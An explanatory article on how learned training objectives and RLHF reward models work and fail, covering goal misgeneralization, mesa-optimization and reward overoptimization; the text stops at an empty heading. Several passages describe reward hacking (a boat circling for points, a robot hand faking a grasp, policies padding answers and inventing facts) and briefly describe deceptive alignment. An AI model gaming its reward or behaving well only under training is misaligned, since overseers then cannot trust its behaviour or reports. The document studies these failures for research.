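# Overseeing AI systems whose training objective is itself learned

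## What a learned training objective is

Machine learning produces computer programs without anyone writing out their behaviour step by step. Engineers set up a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure changes those values until the program does well on some measure, called the training objective. Engineers can write the objective themselves, as a formula or a few lines of code, but in many current systems a second model or an automated search produces it, and people choose only the data or the score used to select it. Such a *learned objective* may be a reward, a loss, a rule for updating parameters or a rule for picking training tasks. Because no one wrote down what the training pushes the system to do, whoever is responsible for the system has to find out.

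A program that drives a car receives camera images and produces steering and braking. Its rule for getting from one to the other is its *policy*. To train it, engineers might record human drivers and measure how far the program's predicted path is from the path the human took. A measure like this, where lower is better, is a *loss*. Or they might put the program in a simulator and give it points for arriving without a collision. Those points are a *reward*, and learning from them by trial and error is *reinforcement learning*. Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, describes reinforcement learning as a cycle in which the environment supplies observations and feedback, the program (the "agent") acts, and the learning algorithm determines how the feedback changes later behaviour. Most training is gradient-based. For every parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would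 improve or worsen the score, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the improving direction and repeats the process. Only the score enters this calculation, so anything the engineers care about that the score omits has no effect on how the parameters change.

### From the intended goal to the trained policy

A learned objective is the third step in a chain of four. The first is the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The second is the *outer criterion*, the data or score used to select the learned objective. The learned objective comes third, and the policy trained on it comes fourth. For the car, the goal is safe and comfortable driving. The criterion might be several thousand judgements by people who compared pairs of recorded drives. The objective would then be a model fitted to those judgements, and the policy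 would be the driving program that scores well under that model.

The criterion used in training is only a stand-in for the goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that learning uses, and gives driving as an example. If the proxy is resemblance to human drivers, good imitation includes some bad driving, because many humans roll through stop signs. Averaging the loss over all examples makes the problem worse. On a wide road a human may sit a little to the left or right, and a model that predicts this spread slightly better lowers its loss a little on a great many examples. A model that assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare hazard raises its average loss very little, because the hazard is rare. The model with the better average loss can therefore be the one that is catastrophic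 on the road.

A learned objective may match the criterion only on the data, or match it for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) describe a system that learns a reward by watching people drive. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever a driver brakes, and the system learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. This reward is consistent with every recording, but drivers don't brake because of the light, and a policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

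The step from objective to policy can fail even if every earlier step is right. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains, models have finite capacity and training stops before reaching the best solution, so a trained model almost surely falls short of its objective, however well people specified it. A more troubling possibility is *goal misgeneralization*, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated by experiment. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly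 reduced the problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for any kind of learning. It occurs when a model in a new setting still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or "want" anything. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When it was paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward.

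In both experiments the researchers knew that the reward was correct, so they could locate the fault in the last step. With a learned objective, they would not be certain of this. An agent that runs past the coin may have misgeneralized, or its reward model may actually reward running to the right.

### Two loops, and what the outer one can adjust

The lower part of the chain has a standard mathematical form. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ for the parameters of the learned objective $f_\eta$. Let $J(\theta; f_\eta)$ be how well policy $\theta$ does on that objective, and $C$ the outer criterion. Then

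$$\theta^{\star}(\eta) = \arg\max_{\theta} J(\theta; f_\eta)$$

$$\eta^{\star} = \arg\max_{\eta} C(\theta^{\star}(\eta), \eta)$$

where "arg max" means the value that makes the expression after it largest. The top line is the *inner loop*: hold the objective fixed and find a policy that does well on it. The bottom line is the *outer loop*: choose the objective whose resulting policy does best by the criterion. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, and *From Data to Rewards* (2025) traces it to the economist von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a leader who must anticipate a follower's response.

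*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two levels can differ. In its toy example, one small network attempts problems or abstains, and a second, the auditor, may flag an attempt as wrong. The human overseer values a correct, unflagged answer at 1.0, a wrong answer that the auditor catches at 0.5 and a wrong answer that it misses at −1.0. These values are part of the criterion $C$. The two networks are trained on separate rewards, which the outer loop keeps changing so that the resulting behaviour scores well on the overseer's values. These rewards need not resemble what anyone wants, so they may be a poor guide to anyone's intentions.

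Theoretical work, such as *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), usually evaluates $C$ at a finished inner solution. Finding that solution takes a lot of computation, so the common shortcut is to alternate one or a few steps of each loop, as *Meta-learning PINN loss functions* (2021) describes for networks that solve physical equations. An objective selected this way has been tested only over short stretches of training.

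Four kinds of learned objective fit the scheme:

| Kind | What the outer loop adjusts | Typical outer criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A model that scores outputs | Agreement with human or AI comparisons |
| Meta-learned loss or update rule | The formula or network that turns experience into parameter changes | Performance of the agents it trains |
| Objective written by AI | Reward code or instructions for grading | Results of trial runs, or a judgement by a person or model |
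| Automated curriculum | Which tasks the policy trains on | How much the policy is learning, or could still gain |

Reward models are the most familiar learned objectives because they are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as fitting a reward model to people's preferences between outputs, then adjusting the language model to score highly with it. In this simple version, the criterion $C$ depends only on $\eta$, because it tests the objective's scores and not the policy.

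A meta-learned rule, by contrast, is judged by how well agents perform when they learn from it, and nobody checks its individual outputs against anything. DiscoRL, built by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, replaces the hand-written loss function with a neural network. Many agents learn under this network in their own environments, and the system adjusts the network in the direction that would have improved their performance (a meta-gradient). *GREMLIN* (2026), which reuses the method, calls the network a "teacher". The teacher takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs the action probabilities that the agent should move towards.

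Language models that write code are another way to find new learning algorithms, and Lehman judged in 2025 that opinion in the field favoured this approach. The ambition goes back at least to Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of around 1980, which revised its own heuristics.

Choosing tasks also amounts to choosing an objective, though this is less obvious. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain that training minimizes an average loss over some distribution of examples, so a proxy consists of both a loss and a distribution. A cow detector trained only on cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand, even if nothing is wrong with its loss function. A system that picks the examples is therefore setting one of the objective's two parts.

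An agent could also choose its own goals. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) asks what would stop such an agent from declaring every state infinitely rewarding. Natural selection presumably prevents this in living things, since creatures that enjoy falling off cliffs do not survive. For artificial agents, Gershman proposes rewarding better-than-expected progress, because no such progress is possible if every state is already as rewarding as it can be.

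### Drift, and the limits of reading an objective

Some objectives are wrong before training begins. Others start out adequate but later diverge from the intended goal, which is called *drift*. Inspecting an objective before training can, at least in principle, catch existing errors, but it may miss future drift.

Drift can occur even when the objective stays fixed. A frozen reward model keeps giving the same score to the same output, but the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model's training data never covered. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows predictably with the strength of optimization. Refitting the reward model to fresh human feedback slows this, but each round helps less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to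 correct faulty rewards in several simulated tasks, then trained new policies on the corrected rewards. In a glucose-monitoring task, the new policies were near-optimal at first, but their performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the reward repair had used.

People can read a hand-written reward, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) shows how small this advantage may be. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. The scoring rule fits in a sentence, but the researchers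 missed how it would interact with the layout of the course, which they could not have learned from the rule alone.

Learned objectives usually have no readable statement. Oh and colleagues note that people can write traditional algorithms as equations, whereas DiscoRL's rule is a neural network. But the obscurity is a matter of degree. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) trained a network to control how far a policy may change at each update, identified the features that mattered in it, and built a second algorithm from them. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) converted learned rewards into simpler equivalents before plotting them, and found the results often much easier to understand.

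There is also an argument for examining the objective rather than the policy, which is that objectives may stay fairly simple while the policies that serve them grow harder to follow. Michaud and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in a strange city cannot predict a friend's turns on the way to the airport but can predict that they will arrive there. The argument is plausible when the objective specifies an end result, but weaker for rewards like those of Agarwal and colleagues, which the outer loop keeps changing to steer behaviour.

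### Goals inside the trained model

So far, a "goal" has been a description of behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the possibility that a trained model has a goal in a stronger sense. In the paper, an optimizer is a system that searches internally among possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the optimizing. Training might produce a network that searches in this way because searching helps with the task. The paper calls this *mesa-optimization* ("mesa" stands for below, as "meta" does for above). The network's own objective is the *mesa-objective*, and the objective used in training is the *base objective*.

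The mesa-objective may not match the base objective outside the training data. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in training, and telling them apart requires a maze with doors of another color, such as blue. Matching the mesa-objective to the base objective is the *inner alignment* problem, while matching the base objective to what humans intend is the *outer alignment* problem.

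Hubinger and colleagues mention the layer above, where the training procedure is itself learned, but set it aside. Suppose the maze reward is also learned, using a model fitted to people's comparisons of maze runs, again with only red doors. The model may have learned to reward reaching anything red. An agent that ignores blue doors and heads for red objects would then be perfectly aligned with its reward, and work on inner alignment would change nothing. An agent that goes to the blue doors would be doing what people wanted, but a test comparing it with its reward would mark it as faulty. The base objective is no longer a fixed reference point for judging the agent, because both may be wrong in the same way.

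Researchers have not settled how far present systems have goals in this stronger sense. Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis of how such goals would develop as speculative. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) treats mesa-optimization as possible for any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including next-word predictors. It also describes *deceptive alignment*, where a model that understands it is in training behaves well so that its objective survives. If the outer loop chooses objectives by observing trained policies, such behaviour would distort that choice too. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, notes that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, frontier systems have, and that alignment research in practice therefore concentrates on behaviour.

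### Three senses of "verifying the objective"

Engineers usually verify a system against a specification, but a learned objective may not have one. "We have verified the objective" can then mean at least three things: that it assigns the right values to familiar inputs, that it assigns the right values to unfamiliar ones, or that people know what policy it produces. Michaud and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these three claims.

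They used a small grid world in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise, with the block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. They fitted a neural network to this reward. On inputs from the same world, its outputs closely matched the true values, so it passed in the first sense. Hand-made test images then showed that the network gave a high value whenever no goal block was visible. When the block was deleted, it returned nearly 1 instead of 0. In a world with goals in both corners, it gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values otherwise, a clear failure in the second sense. Yet policies trained on it did almost exactly as well in both worlds as policies trained on the true reward, because it still gave a higher value for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. The researchers add that this would no longer hold if the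 world contained an object that erased all the goal blocks, since the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it.

The policy an objective produces also depends on which learner trains on it and for how long. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for a simulated running robot from synthetic preference comparisons, then froze each reward and trained fresh agents on it. The more training the original agent received between rounds of comparison, the better it performed and the worse the fresh agents did. The researchers suspect that the comparisons had come to cover mostly good running, so the reward was a poor guide for untrained agents.

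Razin and colleagues prove a related result for language models. A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model is likely to produce. A language model that tends to produce different outputs may learn quickly from the same reward model.

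## Reward models fitted to human comparisons

Most people can read two replies to a question about a lease and pick the better one, even though nobody has a formula for a good reply. Engineers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fit a reward model to many such choices. The gains can be large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

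### From comparisons to a policy

The procedure starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because engineers have trained it to imitate example conversations. The engineers give it a prompt and have it write two or more answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A person then marks the one they prefer. After many prompts, the engineers have a dataset in which each entry holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

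They then build the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual design: take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Write $r(a)$ for the number it gives to answer $a$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices:

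$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95% chance. Training uses no target scores for individual answers. It adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$.

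Reward models never fit human comparisons perfectly. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model trained on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even after training, the model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. These included 8% of pairs that an earlier version, not yet trained on this dataset, had ranked correctly. Labeling errors probably explain some of the mismatches. GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same pairs, agreed with the human on 86% of those that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. The lower agreement may reflect careless labels, or errors that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share despite being trained separately.

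In the last step, the language model becomes the policy, and reinforcement learning trains it on the reward model's scores. Engineers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model learned from answers of the kind that the starting model gives and may be wrong about very different ones. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$, it is

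$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the starting one rarely gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training then maximizes the average reward minus $\lambda$ times this divergence, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this combined objective has a simple form:

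$$\pi^{\star}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to one. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more a small lead in score raises an answer's probability relative to the others.

Real training changes the policy less than the formula implies. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a reward model partway through training and varied the penalty. The policy's response levelled off at about half the implied size. The formula is still useful for seeing which way a reward model pushes the policy.

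### What comparisons leave open

Human comparisons constrain only the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences for that prompt. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, because every answer's weight is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities. The shift is harmless in training, but because each prompt may have its own zero point, raw scores can't be used to tell whether a model handled one question better than another.

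Other changes to a reward can escape notice even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones, for an agent that collects a reward at each of many steps. They call the problem *partial identifiability*, meaning that the data narrow the reward down to a set of candidates but do not single one out. Suppose a person compares whole runs of the agent. We assign each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, using the same number for every starting situation, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a full run these additions cancel, apart from a constant that is the same for every run. The change moves reward earlier or later but does not affect any comparison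 or the best policy. The comparisons also cannot determine the reward for anything the agent could never reach in that environment.

Mistakes by the people comparing options can help show how much better one option is than another. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the options, so doubling every reward would not change the data. If judges err more often when two options are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the error rate shows how far apart the options are. That information matters when an agent must choose between a sure, moderate result and a gamble. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the errors having exactly this form. Human errors probably don't, so the sizes of learned reward differences deserve less trust than their signs.

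These freedoms become dangerous when the environment changes. A step that was impossible during training may be possible in use, and its reward is whatever the fitting procedure happened to produce. For rewards inferred from demonstrations instead of comparisons, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has even slightly different consequences in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any expected value. The proof works only for rewards that depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

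A chatbot's reward model has a more ordinary version of this problem. It has to score any text the policy may later write, but it is fitted to a tiny sample of text that people have compared, and that sample may support several interpretations of what people prefer equally well.

### An example: correct or long

Suppose people compare answers to factual questions. In their data, every correct answer is 300 words long, because it includes the working, and every wrong answer is 100 words long. They prefer the correct one 88% of the time. Let the reward model be a weighted sum of two features:

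$$r = u \times (1 \text{ if correct, otherwise } 0) + v \times (\text{length in hundreds of words})$$

A correct answer scores $u + 2v$ more than a wrong one. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the best fit requires $u + 2v = 2$, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. For example, the model rewards only correctness if $u = 2$ and $v = 0$, and only length if $u = 0$ and $v = 1$. These two versions make the same prediction for every comparison, so they have the same error on the training data and on any new pairs from the same source.

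The learned weights depend on details that nobody chose in order to set them. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would end at $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.8$, which puts most of the weight on length. If the engineer had measured length in thousands of words, the same answers and human judgements would have led gradient descent to put almost all the weight on correctness.

Now train a policy on each of the two pure rewards. Before training, it gives the short wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 49.9% of the time. Once in a thousand times it produces a wrong answer padded out to 800 words, and no such answer appears in the comparisons. Counting from the short wrong answer as zero, the correctness reward gives 2 points to the correct answer and 0 to the padded one. The length reward gives them 2 and 7. The formula for the best policy yields these results as the KL penalty weakens:

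| Penalty $\lambda$ | Correct answers, trained on correctness | Correct answers, trained on length | Padded wrong answers, trained on length | Average score on the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 72% | 2% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 88% | 70% | 21% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 6.9 |

At $\lambda = 2$, the two policies are almost the same, and an engineer who tested them there would conclude that both rewards worked. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy trained on length is nearly always wrong but has by far the highest score in the table. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the answer with the highest reward is the least acceptable and makes up 2% of the starting model's output. On ordinary output the reward still tracks acceptability, so spot checks before training would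 look reassuring.

A common response is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and use the lowest score. Here that would work if one member had learned to score correctness, because the padded answer would then get 0. But members that share pretraining and learn from the same comparisons may all learn to score length. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, cite earlier findings that reward models with shared pretraining make correlated errors. They also trained a policy on the lower of the scores from two reward models built on different families of language model, Qwen and Llama. Judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 61% of the time, against 67% for policies trained on a single reward model. Its answers also became long, averaging 728 tokens (words or pieces of words). The experiment tested one small ensemble in two runs, so it doesn't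 rule out that larger or more varied ensembles would work.

The more direct remedy is to add comparisons that separate length from correctness, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. But someone first has to suspect that length is the problem, and real answers differ in many ways besides length and correctness.

### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

Whether a sufficiently accurate reward model would make these problems unimportant depends on the data as well as on the error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error over the data, and suppose that every possible answer makes up at least a share $p$ of the data. Then the answer with the highest learned score falls short of the truly best answer by at most $\varepsilon / p$. This shortfall is the policy's regret, so low error guarantees low regret if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $p$.

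In language, $p$ is effectively zero, because possible answers far outnumber those in any dataset. An answer that makes up one thousandth of the data can be scored 10 points too high while adding only 0.01 to the average error. So for any fixed average error above zero, some data distribution allows a very bad policy.

The KL penalty does not close this gap. Suppose that every other answer scores 0, that $\lambda = 1$, and that the starting policy gives the overrated answer once in a thousand times. Multiplying by $e^{10}$ gives that answer a weight of about 22, against about 1 for all the others together, so the best policy gives it 96% of the time. A much stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also hold back a rare answer that really was 10 points better just as much.

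One response is to use a pessimistic reward estimate, which marks down answers about which the data provide little information. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The result holds only if the data cover enough of the relevant answers, so pessimism can't make up for missing coverage.

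### The overoptimization curves

In the table above, the score rises throughout while the share of correct answers rises and then collapses. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human judges would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

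They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$, which involves no further training: the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's faults pull it down. Each method has its own values of both. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out.

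The researchers proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The researchers tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

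Random error alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score always raises the expected true score, though by less than the proxy indicates. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to relationships that hold in the data but not outside it. Their example is answer length. In other experiments, they had seen very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

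If this is the cause, fresh comparisons should help, because people would be judging the policy's current answers. The researchers extended their formula to $k$ rounds of training, each with a new reward model, and found that the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$. The second round would add about $0.7\beta d$, and gaining that much again would take two more rounds. They derived this from the fitted curves, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, and did not run the experiment. New rounds would not reduce the losses from random error.

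More comparisons also wouldn't fix choices that people get wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned, from human feedback, to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons by the same people, from the same camera angle, would presumably have rewarded the same behavior. The gold-model design can't capture this kind of failure because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

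### What later work has confirmed and revised

The rise and fall occurs in more than one kind of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from written grading criteria.

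The fall is not inevitable, however. A proxy that scores every answer exactly 3 points too high still ranks them all correctly, so it can't mislead a policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this kind of case to argue that knowing a proxy is imperfect isn't enough to predict how quality will change during optimization. It cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, depending on the conditions, quality may improve steadily, improve and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then improve. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization makes more common.

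Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of similar size and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score was not matched in the gold score, but the gold score mostly levelled off. They attribute this plateau to the KL penalty, and quality slipped a little more when they loosened it. This conflicts less with the 2022 results than it may seem to, because Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and a policy that stops before the decline will show a plateau.

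An average can stay level even when behaviour changes greatly. In the same experiments, Wang, Du and colleagues asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Neither reward model could check facts, but the one built on Qwen gave high scores to confident detail. Policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The reward model built on Llama gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. Policies trained on it invented much less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both reward models had learned from the same comparisons and the researchers had matched them for accuracy, so an engineer could not have used accuracy to predict which habit each would produce.

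Length also accounted for an estimated 14% to 30% of the unsupported gain. In one setting, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Length and recognizable habits such as heavy formatting together explained at most about half of that gain, so much of what the policies exploited remains unidentified.

More comparisons do help. When the researchers picked the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000. Gao and colleagues had found the same direction but no clean rule for it. Aouad and colleagues propose one: the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

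$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers, so a policy can't reliably do better than the best of those. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves only very slowly as the number of draws increases. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%. It also follows that the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data, since a policy that goes further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

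The experiments tested the part of the rule that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human. The fit was excellent, and the results clearly exclude gains that grow in proportion to $M$ or to its square root. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the rule still needs testing on trained policies and on human judgements.

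Some of the damage is predictable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether engineers could predict the effect of editing a reward model, for instance by lowering the reward it gives for headings. Their forecast uses only samples from the current policy. If answers with more headings tend to gain more reward from the edit than other answers to the same prompt, headings should become more common. Across 36 training runs, these forecasts explained 82% of the change in length and formatting after 200 steps. Forecasts of the gap between proxy and gold score were much less reliable over time. They ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, while the ranking of real upgrades to the reward model held. Engineers who rely on a short trial run may therefore choose the wrong repair.

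### When the penalty fails completely

So far the KL penalty has at least limited the damage, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under some conditions it can fail to do so. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. If the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as $e^{-x}$, the errors are *light-tailed*. If it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as $1/x^3$ does, they are *heavy-tailed*.

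Suppose the starting policy gets a score above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Scores above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$. A new policy that raises that probability to one in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.0003 nats, because the two policies behave identically almost all the time. If the probability were $e^{-x}$, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore have arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. If the extreme scores are all error and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the starting policy.

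The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that training would find them. The researchers also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. On text written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03 points. The evidence comes from only two reward models from several years ago, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

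If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why quality fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent. In their example, true quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but its errors on middling answers are large and average out to zero. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, so stronger selection drives average quality back towards zero even though the errors are light-tailed.

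Engineers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. That works when the extreme scores are errors, but some true rewards are also heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Replacing the reward model with checkable answers

For some tasks, engineers can avoid the reward model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did so when training its R1 model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the reward came from fixed rules because a policy becomes more likely to exploit a reward model's score as training goes on. The rules checked, for example, whether a mathematical answer matched the known one or whether code ran correctly. Such checks don't depend on anyone's comparisons, and the policy can't raise its reward by writing in a more pleasing style. In the worked example, a check like this would have given the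 padded wrong answer no reward, regardless of the answer's length or how strongly the policy was optimized.

The company still used some learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a final stage that added model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside the rule-based rewards for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a reliable reward is inherently difficult to construct for some tasks. The lease and the sick dog are tasks of this kind.

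Even when a response can be checked automatically, the check tests only some of its qualities. A rule that compares final answers gives the same reward to a clear solution and to one with 800 words of padding. Training on such checks also does not necessarily undo habits from earlier training. Wang, Du and colleagues studied three series of public models trained first on preferences and then on checkable tasks. Heavy formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during the preference stage and changed little during the later stage.

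## Language models and written rubrics as the source of reward

A rule that compares final answers can't grade a reply to a question about a lease, but a person can write down what a good reply should contain. Engineers can give that text to a language model, called a *judge*, which reads it with the policy's answer and returns a score to train on. The text may be a general principle or a *rubric*, which is a checklist for a single question.

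### How a text becomes a number

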